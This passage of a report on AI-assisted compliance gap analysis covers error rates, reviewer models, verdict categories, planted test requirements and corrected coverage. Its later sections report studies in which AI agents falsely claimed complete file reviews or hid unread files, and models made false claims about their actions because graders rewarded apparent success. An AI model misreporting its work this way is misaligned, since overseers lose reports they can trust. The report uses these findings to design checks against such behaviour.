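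The test used 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, with 37 real gaps. The system found and correctly classified 86.5% of the gaps, and 80% of the gaps it reported were correct. GPT-4o, given the list of types and a few examples, found 65%, and 45% of its reported gaps were correct. Some of the advantage came from leaving simple comparisons to ordinary software. For instance, a fixed rule checked whether a company kept its logs for the legal minimum of six months and was right every time.

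To remove false gaps, a language model reviews all the answers together and deletes a gap if another answer clearly shows that the company meets the requirement. In preliminary tests, this step reduced false positives from 69% to 12%. But at aggressive settings it also deleted real gaps, reducing the share found from 100% to 71%. At that rate, a company with 37 real gaps would have about 11 missing from its report. Driouich and colleagues suggest letting the model delete only gaps that the system was unsure about, but they haven't tested this yet.

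The two systems also treat missing information differently. AspisAI counts a condition as unsatisfied if the company supplied no evidence for it, while ComplianceAtlas skips questions that have no answer. A blank field would therefore count as a gap in one report and be left out of the other, although it doesn't show whether the company meets the requirement.

Real gaps can be harder to detect than these tests suggest. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that missed 23 partial gaps and 17 of 85 full ones. In 35% of the missed cases, the law implied an obligation without stating it. In 29%, understanding the obligation required following at least three cross-references, and in 21% the gap existed only under one country's version of the law.

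### Reviewers that rely on an incomplete record

An organisation might ask a second model to check the first one's verdicts with the help of a record of known links. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when links are missing from such a record. For each of 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced, a model reviewed an answer that cited the old standard as current. The model could see the title, date and abstract of both documents, which were often enough to infer the replacement.

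The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these errors each reviewer caught.

| Reviewer | No record | Incomplete record | Same record, labelled "unverified" | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
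| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four reviewers did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Changing the entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help them catch the errors the record had made them miss. When the researchers gave the models a way to report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, but none of the others used it for more than three. So Gemini had often detected the conflict but lacked a suitable way to report it.

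The warning helped three of the four models but brought back false alarms. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported that 8 of 48 other standards had been replaced, as many as when it had no record. It had made no such mistakes with the incomplete record and no warning. The warning seems to have made the models ignore the record rather than weigh it against the documents.

Shah and colleagues tested only missing links. In a compliance check, a missing link in an old mapping table could lead a reviewer to confirm a false gap. Worse, a wrong link could lead it to confirm a forced fit. The check is therefore safer if the second reviewer reads the requirement and the controls before it sees the table or the first model's verdict. Ordinary software can then compare the two verdicts and the table and send any disagreement to a person.

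Even an independent reviewer will miss many faults. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for faults in engineering requirements that experts had already assessed. The best Anthropic model typically found 47% of the faults and raised false alarms 11% of the time. The models almost always failed to flag requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect, which are hard to recognise from the wording alone.

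### What a gap report should contain

A gap report is checkable if a reader can test each verdict without repeating the whole search. The report needs a written standard for a match, and the people or models who apply that standard should reach similar verdicts. In Yan's study, two practitioners agreed on 111 of the 115 rules that both considered security rules. Yan notes that this agreement shows people can apply the written standard consistently, but doesn't show that the standard is right. An organisation still has to decide whether a control must cover the whole requirement, and whether several controls can satisfy it together.

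The report also needs separate verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | One or more controls satisfy the whole requirement | Check a sample |
| Partial | A control satisfies part of it | Decide whether to fill in what is missing |
| None | The check covered the whole list and found no control that satisfies any part | Confirm the gap, then write a control or accept the risk |
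| Not searched | The check didn't cover the whole list or couldn't open a document it needed | Finish the search |

*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) compares the written security policies of two organisations with 1,007 NIST controls, which served as the requirements. Experts judged that the first organisation's policies fully covered 11% of the controls and partly covered another 42%. For the second, the figures were 13% and 43%. Without a "partial" verdict, the first organisation's reported coverage could be anywhere from 11% to 53%, depending on how the partial cases were classified.

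The boundary between full and partial coverage also caused most disagreements between the experts. A typical case was a policy that required regular access reviews but didn't specify who should carry them out or how often. A reader can judge such a case quickly if the report lists the missing elements. Saha and Shukla's system lists them and keeps the text of the control, the policy passages and their sources in the same record.

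Marking an item "not searched" prevents a lack of access from looking like a gap. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports the results of 396 rule checks by a language model. In 25 checks, the verdict was "missing information", mainly because the rule referred to another document that the model couldn't open. Two more needed manual review, one because the requirements for capital and cash flow were unclear. If the only options had been "compliant" and "non-compliant", the model would have had to guess in all 27 cases.

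The manual reviews suggest adding a fifth verdict, "undecided", for items where the search is complete but the answer is still unclear. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a model that matches news reports to types of incident and can answer true, false or indeterminate. Its instructions are to prefer "indeterminate" to "false" when in doubt. On two topics, it agreed with human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another, though only three or four people rated each topic. The report should state how many items are undecided, since a cautious model could otherwise avoid errors by marking every difficult item undecided.

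An entry for a requirement with no match could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | "Review suppliers' access to company systems every quarter." |
| Verdict | None |
| Standard applied | The control must cover the same people, the same systems and at least the same frequency |
| Nearest rejected control | "Managers review employees' access to company systems every quarter." |
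| Reason for rejection | It applies only to employees, and its text doesn't mention suppliers |
| Search performed | All 120 controls in the current catalogue, each read in full, according to the software's log |

The nearest rejected control gives the reader something specific to disagree with. Someone who knows that the company treats suppliers' staff as employees can correct the verdict immediately. If the nearest control has nothing to do with access, the search probably failed. The reason for the rejection also helps whoever has to close the gap, because extending an existing control may be easier than writing a new one.

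Software can confirm that quoted words appear in the source, but a person or a second model has to judge whether they satisfy the requirement. No quotation can prove that a suitable control doesn't exist, so a reader checking a "none" verdict depends on the record of the search.

That record should come from the software's log, not the model's own account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review collections of files, and compared the agents' reports with logs of what they had opened. All the files fitted within the models' limits, so the agents could have read them. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed that the review was complete or didn't disclose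 the gap.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, while those that read at least part of every file missed 32%. Even the agents that read part of every file hadn't always read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their input, but only 2% of the time when some or all of the evidence was missing. The log for a compliance check should therefore record which parts of each control the model received, as well as which documents it opened.

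A system should also say when access restrictions kept it from reading relevant documents. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) tests systems that aren't allowed to read all the documents they need. In its compliance audits, a system that silently left out the restricted documents always presented its incomplete result as complete, and it scored 0.167 out of 1 for describing what was missing. When the system gave a partial answer with a warning, that score rose to 0.867, and it no longer presented the result as complete.

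### Planting requirements that have no match

Even a detailed gap report can't reveal forced fits among the apparent matches. An organisation can estimate how many there are by planting requirements that no control satisfies in an ordinary check. It can create them as in the deletion experiments, by removing every control that satisfies a known requirement. It should choose these requirements from all the subjects the check covers and mix them with the real ones, so that the model can't recognise them. It then runs the complete check, including any search and review steps, and counts how many planted requirements get a match.

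Each planted requirement needs its own version of the list, with the matching control removed. Removing that control from the list used for all of them could create false gaps for other requirements that depend on it. The planted items must also stay out of the final report.

Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model could find each planted defect when given only the relevant files, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they had corrected it. For a compliance check, a useful equivalent would be to put the missing control back and see whether the model finds it.

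The false match rate can be above zero even when a test finds no forced fits. If the rate is *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none among *n* planted items is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 60 items and a rate of 4.9%, that chance is 5%. Finding none among 60 items therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 5% on the rate. For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation of this bound.

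| Planted items, with no forced fits | 95% upper bound on the false match rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

AspisAI found all three planted gaps, but if we treat its fixed rules in the same way, it could still miss more than half of all similar gaps. One forced fit among 60 planted items would raise the upper bound to about 7.7%.

The bound applies only to gaps that resemble the planted ones. Sixty requirements with plainly stated obligations would provide little information about the implied obligations and chains of cross-references that *ComplianceNLP*'s system missed. If an organisation uses planted items to set a threshold for accepting matches, as in the conformal methods, it needs a fresh set to measure the result.

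### Correcting reported coverage

An organisation that knows both error rates can estimate its true coverage. Let *c* be true coverage, *r* reported coverage, *f* the false match rate and *m* the false no-match rate. The reported matches consist of the real matches that the model found and the gaps that it wrongly matched:

*r* = *c* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*) × *f*.

Solving for true coverage gives

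*c* = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

For the company with 200 requirements, this is (0.89 − 0.60) / (0.9625 − 0.60) = 0.80, so the corrected figure is 80% instead of 89%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is exact here because the example uses the true error rates, but in practice those rates are estimates. Suppose the company had estimated the false match rate by planting 60 items, of which 36 got a match. The 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 47% to 71%. Even if the other two figures were exact, corrected coverage could be from 71% to 85%.

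The corrected figure becomes less stable as the sum of the two error rates approaches 1. In the example, the denominator is 0.3625, so a change of one percentage point in reported coverage moves the corrected figure by almost three points. If the error rates add up to exactly 1, the model names a control equally often whether or not one exists, so its verdicts contain no information about coverage and the formula divides by zero.

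The problem is more serious when the planted items are easier than the real gaps. If the model had wrongly matched only 20% of the planted items, the company would calculate (0.89 − 0.20) / (0.9625 − 0.20), or about 90%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected 89%. A result below zero or above 100% is clearly wrong, but a plausible result like this one can be wrong too.

The formula also assumes that each requirement gets one of two verdicts. An organisation must decide whether partial matches count before it measures the error rates, and then apply the same rule in the real check. Requirements that nobody checked for matches should stay out of the calculation. If the company had checked only 180 of its 200 requirements and corrected coverage among those was 80%, overall coverage could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on the other 20.

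### When high coverage earns a reward

All of this can fail if people benefit from reporting high coverage. A manager with a target of 90% could write more controls, but accepting weaker matches would be easier. Suppose the company loosens its prompt, and the false match rate rises from 60% to 80% while the false no-match rate stays the same. Reported coverage rises from 89% to 93%, although the controls haven't changed. If the company corrects the new figure with the old error rates, it gets 91%, while true coverage is still 80%.

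Choosing software by its coverage figure has the same effect, because a program that names a control for every requirement would always score highest. Developers could make the problem worse by training a model on the approval of customers who like high coverage.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why agents claim to have finished incomplete reviews. If graders see only the final report, an agent may score lower for admitting that it left files unread than for claiming that it finished. They didn't test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI's conclusion that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

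The people responsible for coverage therefore shouldn't also set the standard for a match or choose the planted items. Someone independent should measure both error rates again after any change to the model, the prompt or the standard. Rewarding staff for the number of gaps they find would encourage them to report false ones. It would be better to judge a check by how many planted gaps it finds and how many known matches it keeps, since relabeling a gap as covered improves neither figure.
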